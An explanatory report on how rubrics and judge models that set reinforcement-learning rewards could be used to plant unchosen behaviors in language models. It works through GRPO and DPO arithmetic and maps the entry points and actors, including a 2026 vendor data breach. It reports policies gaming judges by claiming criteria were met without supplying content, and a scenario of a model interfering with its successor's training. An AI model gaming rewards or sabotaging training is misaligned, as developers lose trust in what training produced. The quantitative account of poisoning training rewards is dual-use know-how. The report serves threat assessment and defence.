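# Rubrics and judge models as a way to plant behavior in AI systems

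## How written criteria and judge models came to set training rewards

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained, called the policy, makes several attempts at a task. A scoring procedure gives each attempt a number, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. A short program can compute the reward for an arithmetic problem or a piece of code, but no such program exists for medical advice or an essay. Since 2025, developers have increasingly scored tasks like these last two with a rubric and a judge. The rubric is a written list of criteria, usually weighted, and the judge is a second language model that determines which criteria a response meets.

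Whoever writes the rubric, words the judge's instructions or trains the judge helps determine how the policy behaves. Usually this influence is intended, but the same person could also give the policy a habit that its developer never chose, such as favoring one company's products. How far that is possible depends on the details of training, most of which a reader can work through by hand.

### Rewards that a program can compute

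*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known case of training on checkable answers. The model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, had to put its final answer to a mathematics problem in a set format, such as inside a box, and a rule compared it with the known answer. For programming problems, a compiler ran the model's code against prepared test cases. A second, equally weighted reward scored layout. Neither reward scored the reasoning itself. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

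Guo and colleagues did not use learned reward models, neural networks that estimate how good a response is, for these reasoning tasks. In large training runs, they had seen policies exploit such networks through reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing the intended task better. Reward hacking can happen whenever the reward is a proxy for what the developer wants, and the risk is greater when a model assigns the reward, because a policy can find the model's blind spots by trial and error. They note that a dependable reward is hard to build for writing. The finished DeepSeek-R1 also needed training on general requests, and for those they used learned reward models, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because they had found that longer exposure could lead to reward hacking.

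That work also shows an ordinary way to give a model a habit, which is to add a term to the reward. The model tended to mix Chinese and English in its reasoning, so the researchers added a further reward equal to the share of words in the target language. They accepted slightly worse performance in return for more readable text.

### From ten principles to 305,000 criteria

Before rubrics, the reward for open-ended tasks usually came from human comparisons. People marked the better of two responses, and a preference model, a network that learns to predict such choices, then scored new responses. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, replaced some of the human comparisons with a model's judgments based on written principles. The researchers wrote about ten principles for harmless behavior. A model used them to criticize and rewrite its own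 answers to harmful requests, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the rewrites. The tuned model then produced two responses to each harmful prompt, and a model answered a multiple-choice question about which one better fitted a principle. The researchers trained a preference model on these choices and on human labels for helpfulness, and used its scores as the reward.

Part of the appeal was replacing tens of thousands of labels, which no one can take in, with ten sentences that anyone can read. But this also gives those few words a lot of influence. Bai and colleagues admitted in a footnote that they had picked their principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and added that, because the principles contain so little information, "it's worth studying these bits carefully".

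The next step was to break general principles into small questions. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu and colleagues (2024) turned a safety policy into propositions that are true or false of a given response, such as "the refusal uses judgmental language." A language model classified each proposition, and a fitted formula converted the answers into a safety reward. Mu and colleagues combined this with a separate reward for helpfulness. Meanwhile, more tests were using rubrics written for single prompts. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 dialogues in HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations.

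*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) moved such rubrics from testing to training. The team, at the data company Scale AI, gathered about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific prompts, each with a reference answer, and had OpenAI models write a rubric for every prompt. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. On HealthBench, their best variant scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a policy whose judge rated responses from 1 to 10. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the gain was up to 7%. The advantage was small over a policy whose judge could see the reference answer. A fixed list of four generic criteria did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

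That last result makes oversight harder. The two datasets together hold about 305,000 criteria, most of which have probably never been read closely by a person. Each criterion is as easy to understand as one of Anthropic's ten principles, but the whole collection is nearly as hard to review as the human labels that principles were meant to replace. The criteria also no longer stay fixed. *EvoRS* (2026) describes a progression from broad principles to rubrics for single queries, and then to methods that generate or update rubrics during training. In one of these methods, from *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a language model rewrites criteria as the policy improves, tightening those that every attempt meets and loosening those that none can meet.

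### One training step by hand

Zhang and colleagues give the score in a form that is now common. The judge answers yes or no for each criterion, and the yeses count 1 and the noes 0. With weights w and verdicts z,

reward = (w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₖzₖ) ÷ (sum of the positive weights).

Criteria with positive weights describe things the response should do. Those with negative weights describe faults, so that a yes subtracts from the total.

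A rubric that Gunjal and colleagues print as an example shows how this works. The question concerns a 65-kilogram man whose blood is dangerously acid: how much sodium bicarbonate should he receive in the first four hours? The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 milliequivalents and then recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting too fast is itself dangerous. Leaving out one item about the patient's data, the rubric comes to this:

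- applies the standard formula (weight 5)
- recommends about 150 milliequivalents over four hours (5)
- explains why the first correction is only partial (4)
- shows the calculation step by step (3)
- interprets the base deficit, a measure of the acidity (2)
- does not mention the risk of overcorrection (−1)

The positive weights add up to 19. Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at the question and the judge returns the following verdicts.

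| Attempt | Positive criteria met | Omits the risk? | Points | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all five | no | 19 | 1.00 | +1.37 |
| 2 | formula, dose, reason, steps | no | 17 | 0.89 | +1.03 |
| 3 | formula, dose, steps, interpretation | yes | 14 | 0.74 | +0.51 |
| 4 | formula, steps, interpretation | yes | 9 | 0.47 | −0.34 |
| 5 | formula, steps | yes | 7 | 0.37 | −0.68 |
| 6 | dose, reason, interpretation | no | 11 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
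| 7 | formula, reason, steps | no | 12 | 0.63 | +0.17 |
| 8 | none | yes | −1 | −0.05 | −2.05 |

The last column comes from group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1 and much rubric training since. GRPO compares each attempt with its siblings:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group.

The average is 11 points, or 0.58, and the standard deviation is 5.85 points, or 0.31. In practice, the formula includes a tiny constant to prevent division by zero. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the result depends partly on how the standard deviation is computed. The table divides the sum of the squared deviations by eight; dividing by seven would give attempt 1 an advantage of +1.28 instead of +1.37. Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, explains a variant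 that subtracts the average without dividing by the standard deviation.

The update then raises the probability of every token, or word fragment, in the attempts with positive advantages and lowers it in the others. To keep a single step from changing the policy too much, GRPO compares each token's new probability with its old one and clips the ratio. If the permitted range is 20% either way, attempt 1 stops raising a token's probability once that token has become 20% more likely. Many versions also penalize the policy for drifting far from a reference copy of itself.

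Zhang and colleagues note that one advantage applies to every token of a response, with no separate credit for separate criteria. Attempt 3 fails to warn about overcorrection, but the update still makes the whole response more likely, including the omission. The update also makes all of Attempt 5 less likely, even though it states the formula correctly. It takes many prompts and groups to separate the features that regularly go with high scores from those that only happened to appear in high-scoring responses.

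Dividing every reward by 19 also leaves the advantages unchanged, except in the variant that Patel explains, because it shrinks the deviations and the standard deviation equally. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses another formula, which gives credit for each fault avoided and divides by the sum of all weights regardless of sign. In the example, it changes attempt 8's reward from −1/19 to 0/20 and attempt 1's from 19/19 to 20/20. Every attempt gains one point and the divisor becomes 20, so the advantages are the same as before.

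Differences between attempts in the group therefore drive learning. A criterion that all eight attempts meet, or that all eight miss, adds the same amount to each score and cancels out, whatever its weight. A criterion with a low weight still affects learning if some attempts meet it and others miss it. A twentieth criterion for some unrelated trait would be added to the sum in the same way as the other nineteen.

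### Training on a judge's choices

Rubrics can also shape a policy without supplying a reward during training. The judge picks the better of two responses, and the policy learns from these stored preference labels through direct preference optimization (DPO).

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe the whole procedure in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. They had a language model write a checklist, with importance weights from 0 to 100, for each of 130,000 instructions taken from real conversations. The starting model wrote two responses to each instruction. A larger model scored each response on each checklist item from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged its scores over 25 runs. If an item could be tested exactly, a small program also contributed a score. The researchers then took the weighted average over the checklist, labeled the higher-scoring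 response "chosen" and the other "rejected", and kept only the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item. A single criterion could therefore bring a pair into the training set and also help decide which response was chosen.

DPO trains directly on such pairs, with no separate reward model. In Patel's presentation the quantity to minimize for each pair is

loss = −log σ( β log[π(chosen) ÷ π₀(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected) ÷ π₀(rejected)] ),

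where π is the probability that the policy gives to a response, π₀ is the probability under the frozen starting model, β is a scaling factor, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the chosen response gains probability, relative to the starting model, faster than the rejected one does. The checklist method improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all five benchmarks that the researchers tried, which none of the alternatives did.

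A preference label records less than a list of verdicts. It shows which response won but not why, so anyone who receives only the pairs cannot read the criteria from them. A developer may also store the pairs, pass them on and train on them much later, even after the judge is no longer in use.

Early on, Viswanathan and colleagues found that some policies hacked the reward by writing a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself, which apparently satisfied enough of the checklist. To counter this, the researchers added a "universal requirement" to every checklist, with the maximum weight of 100, that called for a direct, on-topic answer in a suitable tone. They had good reasons and published the wording, but adding this one item was enough to change the grading criteria for 130,000 instructions.

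### Prose that does the work of code

In the bicarbonate example, editing one line of the rubric would change some verdicts, which would change the advantages and then the policy's parameters, without anyone having to approve any step. The rubric plays the role that test cases played in DeepSeek-R1's training. According to Gunjal and colleagues, training on a rubric with a single criterion of weight 1, which a program checks by matching the answer, is reinforcement learning from checkable answers. In that sense a rubric is reward code, even though it looks like a teacher's marking guide and the people who handle it may treat it as documentation.

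Unlike program code, a rubric has to be interpreted before it can set a reward. A test that counts how often a response contains the letter R gives the same result on any computer, but judges can disagree about whether a response "explains why the first correction is only partial." Mahmoud and colleagues gave five candidate judges the same rubrics and responses, for 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts, and compared their verdicts with the majority vote of three leading models. GPT-5 agreed with the panel on about 93% of criteria. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a smaller open model, agreed on 62% in medicine and 67.5% in science, and when it disagreed it was almost always too generous. Because the panel also consists of language models, these figures measure agreement rather than correctness, but a gap of roughly thirty points means that the two judges were in effect applying different rubrics.

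The difference carries over into the trained policy. When Gunjal and colleagues kept the medical rubrics and changed only the judge, the resulting policies scored between 25.0% and 27.9%. This range is modest and narrower than the one they found with judges that had no rubric, so written criteria constrain a judge to some extent.

Even whether a criterion penalizes right or wrong answers can depend on how the judge reads it. One item in their science dataset, with a weight of −1, says that the answer "must not" make a certain mistake about solubility. A judge that reads this literally will say yes to a response that avoids the mistake. The response will then lose a point for being right, and no compiler or test would report the error. The item works only if the judge takes it as a description of the mistake and says yes when the mistake occurs. In their own training runs, the researchers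 avoided the problem by phrasing such items positively and giving them positive weights.

A policy learns to exploit such leniency during training. Mahmoud and colleagues tracked the criteria for which a policy had newly begun to earn credit and measured the share that all three panel models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine over the run. The most common cause was that the judge gave credit for a criterion with two requirements when the response met only one. In the bicarbonate rubric, that would mean full marks for quoting the formula without applying it. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

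A rubric can also leave out something important. Even with the stronger judge, models that graded by the rubric preferred the trained policy, while models that graded without it preferred the policy from before training. Training mostly improved completeness, but factual correctness and concision declined. A reward can therefore go wrong because the judge misapplies the rubric or because the rubric is incomplete, so anyone who wants to know what a rubric rewards has to examine the rubric and its judge together.

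### Where a behavior could enter

The scoring system, or grader, consists of the rubric, the judge prompt, the judge model and the rule that turns the judge's verdicts into a number. The rule is ordinary program code, so reviewers can check it as they would any other code. Someone could plant a behavior in any of the other three parts.

Someone could alter the rubric text by planting a criterion, which is an item or phrase meant to teach the policy something its developer did not choose. The planted criterion may appear in the rubric for one prompt or in thousands. Where a language model writes the rubrics, a change to that model's instructions could affect all of them at once. Rubric text can at least be read, but many people handle it, possibly including outside vendors.

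The judge prompt contains the standing instructions that the judge receives apart from any particular rubric. It is shorter than the rubrics and affects more responses. Gunjal and colleagues publish the prompt for their best-performing variant, which instructs the judge to consider all the criteria together and return one rating from 1 to 10. The software inserts each task's rubric below these instructions. The judge decides how to combine the criteria, since no formula adds up their weights. A sentence slipped into the judge prompt would affect the score of every response in the run without changing any rubric.

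The judge's parameters are the third place to plant behavior, and the hardest to inspect. A judge can acquire a preference during training that isn't written in any document. A judge is compromised when its parameters, or instructions hidden from its user, make it favor something the user doesn't know about. The developer may read every criterion and every line of the judge prompt, find nothing wrong, and still train on skewed verdicts. This applies to preference labels as well as rewards, since the same judge can produce both.

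Access to any of these places is enough to do damage. If someone flips the signs of some weights or makes the judge answer at random, the policy will learn less or learn nonsense. Planting a behavior is harder, because the policy has to acquire a particular behavior without getting noticeably worse at its ordinary tasks, which would draw attention. Patel describes human feedback as noisy but not very biased, and AI feedback as the reverse. Random errors partly cancel over thousands of groups, but a judge with a consistent bias keeps pushing the policy in the same direction. Patel warns that if the judge's principles are flawed, training will "consistently and efficiently" pass the flaws on.

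Reward hacking falls between damaging a model and planting a behavior in it, because the trained model acquires a specific habit, such as writing overviews instead of answers, that nobody chose. Such cases are good evidence that a grader's quirks can become a model's habits, but much weaker evidence that anyone could choose the habit in advance. A drop in benchmark scores after someone tampers with a rubric is even weaker evidence of planting, because careless tampering would also cause it. Strong evidence of planting would be a rise in one behavior, named in advance, while other scores stayed the same.

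## Who writes the criteria and who could change them

Many parties can shape a rubric before it is used to set a reward. Chen and colleagues distinguish three ways of building one: human experts write it, a language model generates it, or people and a model write it together. The experts often work for AI laboratories through an outside company, and the model that applies their criteria may come from another developer. Laboratories seldom discuss these arrangements, so most of what outsiders know comes from vendors' advertising, research papers and the aftermath of one large theft.

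### The market for rubrics

In *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, Kannegieter names Mercor, Surge AI, Turing, Handshake, micro1 and parts of Scale AI as companies that recruit specialists and turn their knowledge into training data. The laboratories have already collected most of the public web, but their models still do worse in fields with little written material, so the laboratories pay radiologists, lawyers and bankers to supply the missing knowledge.

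Mercor, founded in San Francisco in 2023, is the best documented of these vendors. It counts the top five AI laboratories among its customers in *Frontier data for frontier AI*, a marketing page. Mercor's annualized revenue reached $500 million by September 2025, up from $100 million six months earlier, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Kannegieter puts the company's payments to contractors at more than $1.5 million a day.

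Part of that money pays for criteria. In the Conversations with Tyler podcast interview *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, Mercor's chief executive discussed why laboratories need rubrics more than raw text, and why his company pays poets $150 an hour. A closed Mercor job listing, *Rubrics Evaluator (Professional experience) is no longer accepting applications*, directs management consultants to a standing one, with the promise that "Your standards and expertise become the rubric that frontier AI is graded against."

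A laboratory can use a rubric to test a finished model, where an extra item distorts the score, or to set rewards during training, where it can change the model itself. Outsiders cannot tell what share of the purchased criteria is used in training.

Rival laboratories also share vendors, so one dishonest employee at a vendor could reach rubrics meant for several companies' models. According to *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*, a commentator's overview of the industry, Reuters reported that Google planned to leave Scale AI after Meta invested in it, because Scale's other customers feared that their plans would leak to a competitor. A competitor with influence over a vendor might also be able to change customers' material, but the overview does not report that anyone raised this concern.

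### From an expert's opinion to a reward

In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) give an unusually complete account of how a company drafts and checks a rubric in-house. At the Vanguard Group, an American investment company, they trained a small model to rewrite users' questions so that a search system would find the right documents.

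Subject experts first graded about 100 rewritten questions from 0 to 2, based on whether the documents each one retrieved answered the original question. They also explained their grades under four headings: whether the rewrite kept the user's meaning, kept names and other key details, made the question more specific, and was well formed. The researchers turned these explanations into a judge prompt with four weighted criteria. Before training, they compared the judge's scores with held-out expert grades to see whether it separated strong rewrites from weak ones and ranked them as the experts had. They then kept the judge fixed and combined its score with an automatic measure of search quality to form the reward.

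The training set held about 79,000 questions, and the policy produced eight rewrites for each. Expert opinions on 100 examples thus helped to score some 632,000 rewrites. This scale makes the method appealing, but it also gives a lot of influence to the person who turns the experts' explanations into a prompt.

The comparison with held-back grades would catch some tampering. If someone reversed a criterion, the judge would give higher scores to rewrites that the experts had marked down. But if someone added a criterion about a subject that none of the 100 examples touches, every score would stay the same and the judge would pass. The comparison also wouldn't reveal a bias that the experts share, because their opinions supply both the criteria and the grades. The rubric's short length is a better protection in this case, because a colleague can read all four criteria in a minute.

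Vendors handle far more text and rely on sampling and routine checks. *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* lists the usual ones: tasks with known answers mixed in with real ones, peer review, a senior expert's decision in disputed cases, fraud detection, and acceptance by the buyer. Most of these are meant to catch careless or dishonest work, such as a contractor copying answers from a chatbot. A contractor who wrote twenty sound criteria and one slanted one could do well on every check except peer review and the buyer's acceptance, and those would catch the slanted criterion only if a reviewer recognized that it was slanted and not just unusual.

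### Judges borrowed from other developers

Published training recipes often use another organization's model as the judge. Gunjal and colleagues used OpenAI models both to write the criteria and to apply them. Mahmoud and colleagues also used OpenAI models as their training judges. These research projects show that using another organization's judge is normal among researchers, but not how often the laboratories do it for their commercial models.

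The risk depends on whether the supplier hosts the judge or the user downloads it. GPT-4o-mini, which both teams used, runs on its supplier's computers. The supplier could change its parameters or add hidden instructions between training steps, and the user would see only the verdicts. With an open-weight judge such as GPT-OSS-120B, the user downloads the parameters, can keep them fixed, and can ask the judge the same question as often as necessary. The supplier can't change that copy after publication, but the copy will still contain anything the supplier built into the parameters beforehand.

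*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a threat assessment written for American policymakers, discusses a related attack in which someone replaces a legitimate model with a poisoned copy. It recommends checksums, short fingerprints computed from a file, to protect the main model. The same method would reveal that someone had swapped a laboratory's judge. Checksums would not help against a dishonest supplier, because the fingerprint of a compromised judge would match the one the supplier provided.

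The supplier of a public judge does not know who will use it, for which tasks, or with which rubrics, so it would need to build in a preference that shows up across many kinds of grading. A developer worth influencing would also have to pick its model.

In reinforcement fine-tuning services, the customer supplies the grader and the developer supplies the model. OpenAI opened such a service in 2025. A customer uploads example tasks and a grader, which can be a fixed rule, a short program, or an OpenAI model that follows the customer's prompt. The risk is that someone else, such as a consultant who sets up the grader, could edit it without the customer's knowledge. A grader that favors the customer's own products is not an attack, because the customer is entitled to shape the resulting model. With these services, organizations that have no experience training models can now have a grader that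 they need to protect from tampering.

### The Mercor breach

In spring 2026, an intruder gained access to Mercor through an attack on LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to many companies' language models. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), an attacker uploaded two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on March 24 to PyPI, the public repository from which Python programmers install packages. PyPI blocked them after about 40 minutes. LiteLLM's developers believe the attacker got in through Trivy, a security scanner they used on their own code. The malicious versions searched a computer for passwords, cloud access keys and other credentials and sent them to a server outside LiteLLM's control.

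Those 40 minutes led to a much longer intrusion at Mercor. The company wrote in its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), sent to affected experts on June 25, that the malware had let an intruder into some of its systems between March 24 and 30, and that the intruder had downloaded data.

How much data the intruder took is less certain. In *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune that the extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have up to four terabytes. Mercor had not confirmed that figure as of April 6, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026). Samples the group published appeared to include internal messages, support tickets, and videos of contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems. The Next Web, drawing on court filings and the hackers' claims, listed 939 gigabytes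 of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. According to Kannegieter, the sellers reportedly asked $1 million for a copy of the data, which they could also sell to others.

None of those three categories is rubrics, but this is weak evidence that no rubrics were stolen, because text takes up so little space. The roughly 305,000 criteria in the datasets of Gunjal and colleagues would fit in some tens of megabytes, less than one of the stolen videos might need. Nolan mentions unconfirmed reports that the theft exposed customers' datasets and details of their secret projects, and Kannegieter considers it unclear how much of this material leaked. In a statement published on the day of the notice, Mercor (2026) concluded that the effect on customer information was "very limited" and explained that many customers have the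 work done on their own platforms.

Mercor's three best-known customers reacted differently. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, and a spokesman later confirmed the pause and an investigation to the Wall Street Journal (Bindley, 2026, *USA: AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors' data handling*). OpenAI said it was investigating but continued its projects. Anthropic declined to comment to the Journal. The Next Web mentioned an investigation at Anthropic too, but quoted no statement from the company. According to Mercor, all the frontier laboratories had increased their work with it by late June. Mercor has an obvious interest in saying so, and its statement does not name Meta or give an end date for Meta's pause.

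Neither Mercor's statements nor the press reports mention altered training material. They describe copying, which fits the motives, since a group that wants to sell data or extort its owner gains nothing by quietly editing it. Still, this is weak evidence that nothing changed. The malicious code was designed to collect cloud keys and database passwords, which often let the holder change data as well as read it. The notice deals with personal information, so it would not be expected to discuss rubrics. The longer statement lists new security measures, including credential changes and round-the-clock monitoring, but does not mention whether investigators compared rubrics with earlier copies.

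Stolen material could also help a later attacker. Halborn (2026), a security company, argued in a blog post that knowing how OpenAI collects training data might make it easier to poison that data. The claim is untested, but it is plausible for rubrics in particular, because someone who has seen a laboratory's real criteria knows their usual length, tone and weights, and can write a new one that does not stand out.

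### What each actor could reach

Banerjee and Aarne argue that outsiders can poison the web text used in early training, but that poisoning the data used in later training mostly requires inside access, because most of that data comes from private sources. However, an insider can study the filters and write data that gets past them. Banerjee and Aarne also think companies probably vet this later data less strictly, because companies expect attacks through the public web and may underestimate the risk from their own staff. This last claim is an informed guess, since they give no measurements for it.

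The rubric market weakens the barrier that Banerjee and Aarne's argument relies on. They describe insiders as employees with legitimate access to a company's systems, but a contracted expert writes text intended for a laboratory's private data without being its employee. The table lists what this expert and four other actors could change, based on their roles rather than any record of attacks.

| Actor | Entry points within reach | What the actor would need to know | Checks in the way |
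|---|---|---|---|
| Individual contractor | The text of rubrics assigned to that person | Whether the customer will train on them or only test with them | Peer review, a senior expert's decision, the customer's acceptance check |
| Vendor employee | Rubrics across many projects, and the prompt of any model that drafts criteria for the vendor | Which customers train on which projects, and what their reviewers sample | The vendor's access records, the customer's acceptance check |
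| Intruder at a vendor | Rubrics on the vendor's own systems, if the stolen credentials permit editing | Where the files are and when the customer collects them | Monitoring and credential changes, comparison with earlier copies |
| Supplier of an open-weight judge | The judge's parameters, before publication | What kinds of tasks users will grade | Comparison with other judges or with human experts |
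| Laboratory insider | Rubric text, judge prompt and judge parameters | How colleagues review changes and monitor training | Access limits, change records, tests of the trained model |

Contractors have the easiest access to rubrics but can change the fewest. Someone who wrote 200 of the 20,000 medical rubrics that Gunjal and colleagues used would control 1% of them, and would probably never learn whether those 200 had any effect. A vendor employee could change many more, but would still depend on the customer to use them unedited. If customers have the rubrics written on their own platforms, an intruder at the vendor might find few to edit, or might need a second set of credentials.

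Laboratory insiders have none of these problems. Banerjee and Aarne single out two groups. Executives can often override security rules and explain unusual access as a business need. Junior researchers and engineers handle the training data directly, and their actions attract less notice. The law may not deter either group much. Banerjee and Aarne know of no court ruling on whether the main American computer-crime statute covers an employee who subverts a model through access the employer granted.

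They consider governments the most likely attackers and insiders moderately likely, and note that the two overlap when an intelligence service recruits an employee. They largely discount criminals, because theft and ransom pay better and require less skill. The sale of Mercor's data fits that view. But they assume that an attack takes a lot of technical effort, and adding a sentence to a rubric takes very little. A contractor with shares in a drug company, for example, could try it without special skill, although the profit would be just as uncertain as with a harder attack.

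Language models themselves could also influence the criteria. Banerjee and Aarne consider that a model with its own goals might interfere with its successor's training, though they judged that the models of the time probably lacked the ability. Their scenario involves a model tampering with a company's systems. A model that drafts rubrics or serves as the judge would not need to tamper with them, because its assigned work already helps set the next model's rewards.

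### No documented case of a planted criterion

None of these company statements, news reports and assessments describes a case of someone deliberately planting a criterion in a rubric used for training. The closest is a case that Banerjee and Aarne cite as proof that such attacks already happen. In 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories, DeepSeek's R1 model learned from it, and users could then get around the model's safety training. Anyone can write public web text, so the attack required no access to a rubric, a judge or a vendor.

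The lack of a known case is weak evidence that planting is rare. The public learned of the Mercor theft because the thieves advertised it, while a person who had planted a criterion would have good reason to keep quiet. The laboratories do not publish most of their rubrics, so outsiders cannot search them. Even a developer who noticed the resulting behavior could easily mistake it for ordinary reward hacking.

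## How a small bias in the score becomes a habit of the model

Suppose someone has added a planted criterion to a rubric and the developer trains on it without noticing. Each response that meets the criterion earns a little extra reward. Whether the policy forms a habit depends on how that extra compares with everything else that moves the score. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate these influences by writing the judge's score as a sum:

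score = true quality + bias + noise.

True quality is the part of the score that reflects what the developer wants to reward. Bias is the part the judge adds for a feature the developer did not choose. Noise is the part that would change if the judge graded the same response again.

Most of the evidence that random errors in the score do less harm than consistent ones comes from training on problems with checkable answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of that work, concludes that random errors mostly slow learning, and that the damage depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the policy can find the error and reproduce it. A planted criterion is a consistent error that someone designed for the policy to find. According to *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), consistent errors can delay training, stall it or make it collapse, depending on their type.

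### One point in twenty

The positive weights in the bicarbonate rubric add up to 19. A planted criterion of weight 1, for a trait unrelated to the medical question, brings the total to 20 and is worth 0.05 of reward.

In the first case, all eight attempts in a group meet every honest criterion, and one also shows the planted trait. That attempt scores 1.00 and the others score 0.95. The average is 0.956 and the standard deviation is only 0.0165, so GRPO gives the attempt with the trait an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others −0.38. In the original table, the best of the eight answers received only +1.37.

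The weight of the planted criterion makes no difference here because GRPO's division cancels it, so a bonus of 0.005 would give the same advantages as one of 0.05. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) gives the general formula for a yes-or-no reward, which doesn't include the reward's size. When a share p of the attempts earns the reward, those attempts get an advantage of √((1 − p) ÷ p) and the rest get −√(p ÷ (1 − p)). With p at one in eight, the advantages are +2.65 and −0.38. Clipping still limits how far one step can move the policy, so it takes many such groups for the trait to spread.

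Enough noise spoils this result. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) points out that dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies every small difference, including random ones. In its experiments with finely graded, noisy rewards, leaving out the division improved the trained model. A judge that scores one honest criterion of weight 1 inconsistently creates differences as large as the planted one.

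*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes the same inflation in any group that splits seven to one, and recommends the variant of GRPO that only subtracts the average. Under that variant, the attempt with the planted trait would get +0.044, about a tenth as much as the best bicarbonate answer. The choice between two common versions of the algorithm can therefore determine how much a small planted criterion matters.

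Tied groups occur in practice. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, found that late in one run on science questions, all eight responses received full rubric credit in 41.2% of groups. The policy had learned to claim that it met the criteria without supplying the content, and the judge often gave it credit. A run with a stricter judge would probably have fewer ties. A tied group normally has no effect on training, apart from any length penalty or other extra term. If a planted criterion breaks the tie, the group teaches only the planted trait.

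In most groups, especially early in training, the honest scores differ, and those differences would still determine which attempts the update favors. If the honest scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the planted criterion adds only about 0.25 standard deviations to an attempt's advantage. In the bicarbonate table, where the spread is larger, attempt 6's advantage would rise from 0.00 to +0.15 if it alone showed the trait, and the others would each lose about 0.02.

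Over many groups, however, those differences in quality partly cancel, while the bonus does not. If one attempt per group shows the trait and the trait is unrelated to quality, the bonus exceeds chance by two standard errors after about 73 groups. Wang, Shi and colleagues used 512 prompts with eight responses each in every training step. A trait present in 1% of responses would appear about 41 times per step, so the bonus would stand out from chance after two steps, though the habit would take much longer to form.

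Training also tends to increase the influence of the planted criterion. As the policy learns the honest criteria, its attempts become more alike and their scores vary less. When the standard deviation falls from 0.2 to 0.05, the same planted point is worth almost a full standard deviation. So a planted criterion could have little effect while the policy is still learning the task and a large effect near the end of training.

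### How far the habit could spread

An advantage gives the direction of one update. To estimate where the updates end, one needs the penalty for drifting away from the reference copy of the policy. The penalty is a coefficient, β, times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For training that maximizes the reward minus this penalty, Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, give the best possible policy:

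new probability of a response = old probability × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ a constant.

Among equally good responses, the formula multiplies the odds of the planted trait (its probability divided by the probability of its absence) by exp(0.05 ÷ β). If β is 0.01, this factor is e to the 5th power, or about 148. A trait present in 1% of responses has odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying by 148 raises the odds to about 1.5 to 1, so the trait would appear in about 60% of responses.

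The result depends heavily on β. The table uses four values: 0.1, from Mroueh's experiments; 0.04, which Vojnovic and Yun report as the default in a popular training library; 0.01, from the example; and 0.001, which Wang, Shi and colleagues used.

| Penalty coefficient β | Odds multiplied by | A 0.1% habit becomes | A 1% habit becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.16% | 1.6% |
| 0.04 | 3.5 | 0.35% | 3.4% |
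| 0.01 | 148 | 13% | 60% |
| 0.001 | more than 10²¹ | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

These figures assume that training continues until it reaches the best possible policy, that the judge detects the trait every time, and that every rubric contains the planted criterion. A contractor who controls 1% of the rubrics would add an average of only 0.0005 to the score per response. If the policy treated all prompts alike, a habit that appeared in 1% of responses would rise to 1.05% at β = 0.01. The habit could grow much more on that contractor's own topics if the policy learned to distinguish them.

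The calculation also assumes that the trait is unrelated to quality. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a condition that doesn't require this assumption. A trait spreads if the responses that show it have a higher average value of exp(reward ÷ β), under the starting policy, than the responses that don't. If a trait always lowered the honest score by 0.05, the loss would cancel its bonus and the trait would become neither more nor less common. A trait that tends to appear in good answers would spread even without a planted criterion.

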